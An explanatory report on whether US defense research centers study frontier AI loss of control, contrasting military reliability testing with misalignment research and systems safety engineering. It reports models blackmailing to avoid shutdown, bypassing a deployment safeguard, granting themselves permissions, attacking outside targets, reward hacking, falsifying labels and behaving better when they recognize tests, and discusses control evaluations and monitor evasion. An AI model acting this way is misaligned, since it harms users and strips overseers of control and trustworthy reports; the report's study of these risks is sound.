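# Whether US defense research centers study loss of control and frontier AI risk

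## The four centers and the risks in question

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) does long-term research for a US government office, its sponsor, under special contracting rules. A university, another nonprofit or an industrial firm runs the center, while the sponsor oversees it, approves its work and supplies most of its money. Under *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the government's purchasing rulebook), a center meets a special long-term need that neither an agency's own staff nor its existing contractors can meet as well. For this work, its researchers get more access to government and supplier data, some of it sensitive or proprietary, than a normal contract allows.

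The organizations that run such centers for the US military include the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), CNA, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute (SEI). All four advise on many technologies, including artificial intelligence, and much of their AI advice concerns whether military systems work dependably. It is less clear how much they also study the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, including the possibility that people lose control of them. Outsiders can check only the centers' public record, which is incomplete because research on sensitive data often stays unpublished.

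### Who runs the centers, and for whom

IDA is a nonprofit corporation that runs three FFRDCs. Its Systems and Analyses Center works mainly for the Department of Defense. That center spent $247.9 million in federal research money in fiscal year 2025, and the department supplied $227.1 million of it, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*. A second center does communications and computing research for the National Security Agency. The third, the Science and Technology Policy Institute, spent $8.4 million and gets most of its money from the National Science Foundation.

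The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) briefly describes its AI work in *Enhancing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, which lists designing tests and metrics, studying how well people and AI perform together, using statistics to search for failure modes, and "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. IDA also builds benchmarks for generative models and advises agencies on how to adopt AI faster.

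CNA is a nonprofit whose FFRDC, the Center for Naval Analyses, works for the Department of the Navy. CNA specializes in operations analysis. Its analysts study how naval forces exercise and fight, and they advise commanders on tactics, plans and purchases. With that background, CNA is more likely to study how a commander would use an AI system than how an engineer would build one.

Lincoln Laboratory is an engineering laboratory that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the Department of Defense. Its staff design and test prototypes, such as radars, sensors and communication links. The laboratory's *Organization of Technical Groups* (2025) shows nine technical divisions, covering subjects from missile defense to biotechnology. The group for AI technology and systems is in the cybersecurity division, alongside groups for cyber operations and secure systems. A separate group in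 the engineering division works on control and autonomous systems.

Carnegie Mellon University runs the SEI, which works on software engineering, cybersecurity and the engineering of systems that contain AI. Its sponsor has always been part of the Department of Defense. Sponsorship passed from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in June 1997, and then to the Army in December 2004, according to the National Science Foundation's *Master Government List of 36 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*.

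RAND, a larger and better-known nonprofit, is in the same legal category. It runs three defense FFRDCs: the Arroyo Center for the Army, Project AIR FORCE for the Air Force, and the National Defense Research Institute for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Project AIR FORCE spent $55 million in fiscal year 2025, all of it from the Department of Defense. RAND has published on loss of control, so FFRDC status alone cannot explain why another center has not.

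### The vocabulary of military AI testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. For example, staff at a military headquarters can use the same commercial model to summarize intelligence reports and draft a supply plan. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff without delay.

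Most of the military's established terms for AI quality predate these models. Reliability is how dependably a system performs its intended function under stated conditions. A reliable autopilot brings a drone home on nearly every flight in the weather its designers planned for. Robustness is how well a system performs when its inputs are unusual, degraded or chosen by an adversary. A robust autopilot still brings the drone home when the enemy jams satellite navigation. NSPM-11 gives nearly the same definitions of both terms.

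Test and evaluation is the military's formal process for determining whether a system works and is fit for use. In a typical test, a crew fires a new air-defense weapon at target drones on a range while testers record hits, misses and operator mistakes. Assurance is broader and means the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's behavior in a given use. An example is the file of test results, analyses and known limits that an admiral reads before sending an unmanned boat through a busy shipping lane.

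Misalignment means that a system pursues objectives other than those its developers or operators intended. If officers tell a maintenance-planning system to raise a squadron's readiness score and it edits the records instead of ordering parts, the system is misaligned, even if it edits records very reliably.

NSPM-11 has two other terms that are closer to the risks in question. "Steerability" is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives, and a system that lacks it could well be misaligned. "Controllability" is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The president told agencies to prioritize research on both, along with reliability and robustness, but the memorandum sets no threshold for steerability or controllability. It also covers control over suppliers, requiring agencies to make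 sure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which the military depends. A supplier could fully comply with this and still deliver a misaligned model.

### Control of a weapon

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. In NSPM-11, the president ordered an update within 90 days, making it due in early September 2026. No revised text appears to have become public by early December.

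The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no formal definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* attributes the vagueness to a deliberate choice, which US diplomats defended in 2016 by arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the setting.

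Two dangers recur throughout the directive. The first is unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent permit. The second is interference by unauthorized parties, such as an enemy who breaks into the weapon's software. Most of the causes of failure the directive lists are familiar from other weapons, such as human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations.

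The remedies also come from weapons engineering. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt, and must analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior". Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get more input. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior.

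This last requirement addresses something close to what frontier AI researchers worry about, but the directive excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, and autonomous systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on its own) that defends a military network. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the directive covers agents that help plan strikes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes going further by treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

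Human approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it appears. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said it may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene. Approval could fail in this way even if nobody has hijacked the software and it is working as designed.

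### Control of a general-purpose system

In frontier AI work, loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain, correct or stop a general-purpose AI system. It can happen without an enemy or a weapon. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) gives a similar definition: "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

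"Loss of control" has other meanings in other fields. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, surveyed how industries use the phrase. In defense documents, they found it applied to adversaries gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, lost or stolen information, mishaps in air combat, and interference with command and control. Searching a defense center's publications for the phrase would therefore return many results unrelated to frontier models and miss relevant work that uses other terms.

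Definitions of loss of control for AI differ too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large international group of experts, uses a narrower definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a real incident in which a coding agent deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The European definition arguably covers this incident, but the international report's does not, because people easily regained control.

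Their answer is to sort events into three grades, according to how much harm they do and how hard it is to interrupt:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. Containment is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be. Human extinction is the example they give.

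To place the boundaries, the researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government assessment of national-level threats.

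The grades are more useful as vocabulary than as measurement. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, so none falls in the deviation range, and the scenarios don't help locate that range's upper edge. The researchers also used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot distinguish a terrible but brief disaster from a milder one that nobody can end. They acknowledge that the boundaries are not exact. They also left out futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses its power to decide, because they considered the cost of such outcomes too uncertain to estimate. Still, the grades give defense readers a useful way to distinguish an agent that ruins a database from one that nobody can shut off.

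### Three cases

In the first case, an enemy breaks into the control link of an armed drone and turns it on the troops who launched it. Directive 3000.09 directly addresses this, both as interference by an unauthorized party and, once the drone fires, as an unintended engagement. It is not loss of control in the frontier sense, because a person, though an enemy, still controls the drone, and the drone need not contain a general-purpose model. The natural defenses are secure communications and tamper-resistant hardware.

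If a targeting model labels a school bus as a missile launcher and the weapon fires, that is also an unintended engagement. The fault is one of reliability if the bus was an ordinary sight under the stated conditions, or of robustness if smoke or enemy decoys caused the error. Operators have not lost control in the frontier sense, because they can still switch the model off, retrain it or stop acting on its labels. The distinction is not sharp, however. Stix and colleagues count malfunctions, as well as misalignment, among the events that could set off a loss of control, provided the system already has enough access and capability to do great damage. While a labeling error in a narrow classifier leads to one wrong strike, a comparable error in a general-purpose agent that can issue orders across a whole command might spread before anyone noticed it.

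In the last case, a logistics agent built on a frontier model has permission to read a supply database but not to change it. Unable to finish its task, the agent finds an administrator's password in an old file, logs in and changes the data. The directive does not cover the agent, since it is neither a weapon nor part of one. A test that scored only finished tasks would not reveal a problem either, because the agent did finish. If a technician notices, cancels the password and restores the data, the event is a deviation in Apollo's terms. It becomes loss of control if the agent has also altered the logs, or copied itself to machines the technician cannot reach, and people can no longer stop it.

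The remedy depends on why the agent acted as it did. It may have treated the restriction as an obstacle to a goal its operators set, or it may have been pursuing a goal they never intended. A single login looks the same from outside in both cases. Distinguishing them requires evidence of how the model behaves across many situations, including ones where it has reason to believe nobody is watching.

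### Four questions for each center's record

The cases differ in what kind of system is involved, how much it does on its own, why it goes wrong and whether people can stop it. Each difference gives a question to ask about a center's published work.

1. **Does the center study general-purpose models?** Research on large language models counts. Research on a missile seeker that recognizes one class of ship does not.
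2. **Does it study agents acting on their own?** A model that answers an analyst's questions is not enough. The work has to concern systems that run code, change records or send orders without a person approving every step.
3. **Does it study models that pursue or conceal unintended goals?** Errors that come from poor data or jamming belong under reliability and robustness. Tests of whether a model cheats at its task, or behaves differently when it recognizes a test, belong under this question.
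4. **Does it study harm that people cannot halt or reverse?** Much safety work takes for granted that the off switch functions and that someone will reach it in time. Work that counts asks what happens when shutdown fails, when damage spreads faster than people can respond, or when recovery is impossible.

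## The case that reliability testing misses misaligned frontier models

A test that counted only finished tasks would have passed the logistics agent that broke into the supply database. Two policy papers argue that military testing in general has this weakness when applied to frontier models. *Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, surveys research on misalignment and draws lessons for defense and intelligence agencies. Pistillo and Stix (2025) propose specific tests in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, written on behalf of Apollo Research.

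Neither paper names IDA, CNA, Lincoln Laboratory or the SEI. The criticism concerns defense testing in general, and whether it applies to these four centers depends on what they have published. The papers are also not fully independent, since each thanks one of the other's authors for comments. Apollo runs the kind of evaluations it recommends, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supported the CNAS paper.

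### Unreliable systems and misaligned ones

In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software kept it from intercepting a Scud missile, and 28 American soldiers died in Dhahran. In 2003, Patriot systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. Such failures drove decades of investment in testing, which CNAS considers reasonably effective for conventional software because engineers can trace the rules a program follows. A neural network instead relies on as many as trillions of numerical parameters that are set by training rather than written by engineers, who cannot tell from them what the network will do in a new situation.

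CNAS then separates two reasons such a network might fail. It may be unreliable, meaning that it has the right objective but sometimes falls short of it, or misaligned, meaning that it has learned a different objective, which it may pursue very competently. A system can learn the wrong objective through specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which it finds a way to score well without doing the task. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a robotic arm to grasp objects, but the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the people watching. A system can also learn the wrong objective through goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the system learns an objective that merely coincided with it during training.

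The Department of Defense's definition of reliability blurs this distinction. Under its testing guidebook, which Pistillo and Stix quote, a system should do well what its designers intended and "dependably not do undesirable things". A misaligned model fails that definition. CNAS wants agencies to treat alignment as a separate problem from reliability, while Apollo treats misalignment as one way of being unreliable. The practical difference is small, because testers still have to look for undesirable behavior to find it, even if the definition of reliability rules it out.

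### Greater capability with the wrong objective

Improving a targeting system that is merely poor at recognizing targets reduces its mistakes. But if the system has learned to pick the wrong targets, CNAS points out, improving it may only make it better at finding them. This is hard to dispute, though it applies only once the objective is wrong and does not imply that more capable models go wrong more often.

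Results from recent models suggest that more capable models are often better aligned. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, compares Astra with its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with each model, and an automated monitor flagged behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In a separate simulation by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 is less aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models.

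But a model that lapses less often can still do as much harm if each lapse does more damage. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber capability, meaning it can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly, it still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

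Clear instructions therefore removed most of the problem but made the rest hard to find. At a rate of 2 in 500, a tester who ran the exercise 100 times would probably see nothing wrong.

### Passing the test with the wrong objective

The standard illustration is an agent that researchers trained to cross obstacle courses and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the course, and the agent reached it every time. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin.

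Varying test conditions can expose a wrong objective, but with a general-purpose model it is hard to know which conditions to vary. Moving the coin was enough to expose the wrong objective in the coin experiment, so a better original test could have caught it, and the realistic testing that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons already varies conditions. However, a coin course has few features, while a general-purpose model has learned from an enormous range of human writing and may meet wartime situations that nobody rehearsed. CNAS, for example, worries about systems that learn tactical success with no regard for escalation, a flaw that an exercise scoring only battles won would not reveal.

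A hidden flaw can also survive efforts to remove it. Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to behave harmfully only when a specific trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior persisted through further safety training. Because the researchers planted the flaw themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often one arises by accident, but it supports CNAS's advice that agencies find out how a developer trained a model rather than rely only on testing its outputs.

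### Errors that build on one another

CNAS argues that an imperfect logistics algorithm wastes some resources, while a misaligned one could push plan after plan in the same direction until it created a systematic weakness, and might resist correction. CNAS offers no experiment to support this comparison, and its opening example partly undermines it. The Patriot's timing error also grew in one direction the longer the battery ran, although the software had no learned objective. Safety engineers have methods for failures that spread through a system, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken parts.

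Active resistance to correction has less precedent in ordinary software. The best-known evidence is a June 2025 Anthropic experiment that put leading models in simulated companies, where they could read employees' emails and send their own. The models faced either a threat of replacement or a conflict between their assigned goals and the company's directives. In one scenario, leading models discovered an executive's extramarital affair and regularly used it as blackmail to avoid being shut down.

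Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the Anthropic researchers acknowledged that a real deployment was unlikely to present so many suggestive cues at once. CNAS accepts this and adds that models have so far misbehaved more severely in experiments than in actual use. It still counts the results as failures, arguing that they limit what a developer can promise about less contrived situations. That is a fair point about assurance, but it doesn't help estimate how often a deployed model would behave this way.

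The scenarios also became less informative with newer models. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios that included blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The company said the model had shown many clear signs of recognizing the tests, so it did not trust the results to represent behavior in real emergencies (quoted in Willison, 2025).

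Evidence from ordinary work is less dramatic but more useful. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use and found that it sometimes invented facts and citations, or claimed to have done things it had not, while its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user. In one case flagged as serious, a user asked Astra to deploy an emergency change from unreviewed code. When a safeguard blocked the deployment, Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception. In another, it gave a recurring agent every available permission and turned off the approval step for individual actions.

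These cases closely resemble the logistics agent's use of the stolen password. OpenAI attributes most such behavior to eagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions too permissively. None of Astra's flags reached the monitor's highest level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. So far, the replayed tasks show isolated overreach more than errors that build toward a hidden goal.

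### Recognizing the test

A language model, unlike a missile, may behave differently in a test than in real use, because it can find clues in its instructions and surroundings that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, more testing of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

In some of Anthropic's misalignment evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be being tested more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this recognition, the model became more prone to misbehave, so recognizing the tests had made its results look better. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* notes that misbehavior rose only in some cases and that the altered model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

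Those results date from 2025, and newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real exchange, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

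The researchers asked the question outright, so the scores measure an ability, not whether models use it unprompted. Differences in writing style between models also complicate the comparison. Among real-use transcripts, the model that produced the transcript accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

Studies of unprompted behavior support the same conclusion. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning expressed awareness of testing in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6 percent. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The encouraging figure of 17 false labels in 10,000 runs comes from the same evaluation.

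Counting remarks about being tested can miss models that recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six publicly downloadable models, with 3,000 outputs from each on an honesty test. At least 93.9 percent of every model's outputs contained no sign of test awareness, but this doesn't show how many of the models recognized the test and didn't mention it.

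Anthropic has tried to get around this by examining Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts, signs of test recognition were connected to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

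*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. The task had a tempting shortcut, and some runs included an added line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. Still, a nearly fivefold drop from one added sentence is a reason to worry about certifying models based on tests that are labeled as tests.

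Developers may not be able to remove test awareness by correcting one mistake in training. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn argues that it seems to emerge on its own, since Claude Opus 4.5 reached a level similar to Sonnet 4.5's despite a different training procedure.

One good objection is that some awareness of being tested comes from the task itself, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) point out in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. If a high-stakes request makes a model suspect a test, the same request would probably do so in deployment, and the test would still be representative. This could easily happen in a military headquarters, where a real crisis may look much like an exercise.

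Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it believes nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Astra often considered that the UK institute's hacking exercises might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced Astra's attacks. According to OpenAI, a model could also recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the testers will reward it for following dangerous instructions.

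Test awareness also does not explain every improvement. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra showed awareness more often than Sol (9.6 percent against 2.8 percent). When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still drew about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. Overall, the evidence is strong that models increasingly recognize tests, but much weaker on how far, and in which direction, this distorts a given result, so a testing officer cannot simply apply a correction.

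### Apollo's tests for reliability and governability

Pistillo and Stix would keep the defense department's existing principles but change the evidence agencies need to satisfy them. They worry most about scheming, in which a model pursues misaligned goals while hiding its objectives or abilities. They write that no evaluation can yet guarantee that a model will behave as intended, so testers should do something like a background check and look for disqualifying behavior.

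To assess reliability, testers would check whether a model disables its oversight, tries to copy itself elsewhere, deliberately underperforms, sabotages work, secretly passes information to others, games a metric, gains access to restricted tools or lies. They would record how often each behavior occurs and in what circumstances. Misbehavior would matter more if the model developed a bad goal by itself than if testers supplied the goal and strongly nudged the model to pursue it.

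The department's governability principle requires that people be able to switch off a misbehaving system. Apollo would test this partly through control evaluations, in which a red team acts as a misaligned model and tries to get past the monitoring, approval steps and access limits that surround the real one. Apollo compares these controls to a second parachute, since tests may fail to detect scheming. The result is meaningful only if the red team evades the controls at least as well as the model could, and if the controls work as well in the field as in the exercise. Human testers will find it harder to match models at evasion as the models gain expert hacking skills.

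These evaluations would fit into the military's current process. Testers would run them in a controlled environment during developmental testing, then repeat them under realistic conditions, beginning with low-stakes, unclassified tasks such as document automation. If a model behaved suspiciously, testers would send it back for closer study. Agencies would set acceptable failure rates in advance in the Test and Evaluation Master Plan, which already lays out a program's tests and thresholds. While new guidance was pending, they could write the same requirements into prototype contracts and withhold production contracts if the models failed.

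The main difficulty is setting an acceptable failure rate. Pistillo and Stix suggest that it could be zero for some uses, such as warfighting, but they acknowledge that current science is not advanced enough to set a precise threshold for scheming. Tests are also less reliable when the model recognizes that it is being tested, as Apollo found with Astra.

### The model as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison with personnel. An insider risk combines authorized access with actions that can damage national security, whether "wittingly or unwittingly". Frontier models increasingly have this access. They run on classified networks, the department's GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users, and agents that personnel build there can work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. In experiments, models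 have also taken actions that could amount to leaks, sabotage or theft if they occurred in government service.

However, most insider-risk rules refer to a "person" or "personnel", so existing programs may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial testing, continuous monitoring and controls that limit harm when the other two fail. They cite the SEI's insider threat center as a source on human insiders and do not criticize its work.

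The analogy is useful because an agency can treat a model's conduct as a security problem without first determining the model's goal. The logistics agent's conduct would qualify whether the agent had a hidden goal or only pursued its assigned one too aggressively. But an agency can put a model through the same situation thousands of times and set its permissions one by one, which it can't do with an employee, so the claim that models are "functionally indistinguishable" from human insiders goes too far. Models also carry a risk of their own, as CNAS warns that if one model dominates across agencies, a flaw in it becomes a single point of failure. Pistillo and colleagues themselves caution that misbehavior in adversarial experiments does not necessarily carry over to deployment.

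### Limits on access and human approval

An agency that cannot tell whether a model is misaligned can still limit what the model can do. CNAS acknowledges that agencies generally do this already. Analysis systems have restricted access to data, planning systems cannot execute decisions, and systems that assist cyber operations run in isolated environments under human oversight.

*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) offers a method for choosing such limits. In its example, an analyst with a secret clearance asks a model to summarize 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top secret briefing, and some lines have no classification marking. Of four possible responses, one is right, one overclassifies the unmarked lines, and two could release top secret material. The model might hold ten permissions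 for this work. Removing its permissions to write markings onto the notes and to summarize unmarked lines blocks the three wrong responses and leaves the right one available.

This method works the same way whether the model is ignorant or misaligned, so it is a serious answer to the whole argument from misalignment. However, it is only a worked example, and it assumes that the limits hold. It also identifies dangerous permissions from a model's wrong answers, so it would not identify any if the model recognized the benchmark and answered correctly.

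Human approval can help too. In deliberately difficult tests of office work, OpenAI instructed its models to pause for the user's consent before certain consequential actions. The rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 to 8.0 percent for Sol, and from 3.4 to 3.0 percent for Astra. But such an instruction works only if the model follows it. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, Astra often tried to ask for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Software that blocks an action until a person approves it would be a stronger safeguard.

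CNAS's main reply is that agencies give up more by restricting models as the models improve. A planning system that can connect to command systems is more valuable than one that cannot, so agencies will face pressure to relax restrictions, particularly in a department that ranked slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment in its January 2026 AI strategy. CNAS is most concerned about two uses where mistakes may be irreversible. A model that helps develop other models could pass its flaws on to them, and one with strong hacking skills could copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could no longer modify it or shut it down.

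CNAS wrote that, as recently as 2025, copying of this kind was not a pressing concern because models lacked the necessary cyber skills and autonomy. Astra's Critical rating in September 2026 makes that reassurance out of date. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents involving model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

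## The case that defense safety engineering already covers loss of control

A safety engineer could explain the logistics agent's break-in without mentioning misalignment. Someone had left an administrator's password in a file the agent could read, and the agent used it to get into the database. A careless clerk or a foreign spy could have used the same password, and a technician could fix the flaw without knowing anything about the agent's goals. On this view, loss of control is a new name for a problem that engineers of nuclear plants, aircraft and weapons have worked on for decades.

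### The older standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have borrowed defense safety engineers' vocabulary and weakened its meaning. They call this "safety revisionism". They want the general-purpose models that the military uses to meet the same standards as other defense systems.

Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is the safety case. In established practice, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. The public and its representatives first decide how much risk to tolerate, and the safety case then shows that the system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West read Google DeepMind's safety framework as reversing this order by using safety cases to set the limit. They also object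 to developers' promises that a model will not undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe, because developers neither quantify these promises nor define "undermine" or "catastrophe".

The older standards do include numerical limits. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should never cause more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers rate protective functions, such as an emergency shutdown, by how often they fail when needed. There are four "safety integrity levels", ranging from the lowest, where a function may fail in 1 to 10 percent of cases, to the highest, where it may fail no more than once in 10,000.

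A threshold also has to be set for a particular use. Aviation authorities certify a specific aircraft design against specific airworthiness rules, not "vehicles" in general. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that, for the same reason, a model's score on general puzzles is little evidence of whether it is fit for command and control or for finding targets. An official who sees the words "safety case" may assume that a system has met military standards when it has only "a veneer of safety".

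This criticism identifies a real weakness in the proposals for testing misalignment, since Apollo concedes that current science cannot set a precise failure threshold for scheming. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) also partly supports the criticism. The frontier developers' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but Mylius found no systematic method in them for identifying hazards.

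However, the numbers are hard to apply to a language model, because a model that detects tests may behave differently in them than in service. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Running that many is feasible for software, as OpenAI's replay of more than 54,000 coding tasks shows, but the calculation assumes that the system's behavior stays the same outside the trials.

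Khlaaf and Myers West also set aside claims about models acting on their own as speculative and unverifiable. That position was easier to defend in April 2025, before the UK AI Security Institute counted how often Astra attacked outside computers in its exercises. Under clear instructions the rate was 2 in 500, which is the kind of figure the older standards call for. The rate comes from a contrived setting and is not an estimate of failures in service, but it shows that testers can measure such behavior, so a safety case for a military agent could include such a measurement. Khlaaf and Myers West's definition of safety would allow this, because it covers harm from a system's "intent" as well as from its faults.

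They also don't think the military already applies its own standards to these models. Task Force Lima, which the Department of Defense set up to evaluate generative AI, tested general capabilities instead of starting from established safety practice. A unit for rapid experimentation then replaced it. They therefore argue that the older methods would protect the military if it used them.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

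Another group of safety engineers puts less weight on thresholds and more on how the parts of a system constrain one another. Their approach comes largely from Nancy Leveson at MIT, whose accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Fillingham, who has applied STAMP to AI, explains that an accident happens when nothing enforces the limits that keep a system safe, even if every component works correctly. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) makes the same point about AI, where analysts often examine the data or the model separately and overlook hazards that come from their interaction.

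If safety is a property of the whole system, the system can be safe even if its AI model is untrustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take this idea furthest in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They consider aligning opaque models intractable and want engineers to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI". They propose instead treating the model as an untrusted black box and surrounding it with external checks, so that no single failure can cause an accident. In a self-driving car, for example, conventional software that engineers fully understand can check what the AI proposes before the car acts on it.

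Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, reached a similar view after a STAMP workshop at MIT. His *AI Safety Is a Category Error* starts with the system, its goals and the losses its stakeholders would not accept. He advises building safe systems rather than waiting for AI to be safe (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

Defense agencies already do some of this when they limit a model's access to data and commands, but Bloomfield and Rushby say the approach gets harder when the AI does most of the work, because the checker then probably needs AI too. With general-purpose agents, it is often difficult even to specify a correct result. They want checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and are "demonstrably more reliable", but an agency that gives its hardest work to the best model available may have nothing better to check it with.

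They worry less about this because they consider human-level general AI remote, and they would prefer regulators to focus on systems only a little more powerful than those of October 2025. Astra received its Critical cyber rating less than a year after that date. An agent with that rating is harder to constrain with external checks, whether or not it counts as generally intelligent.

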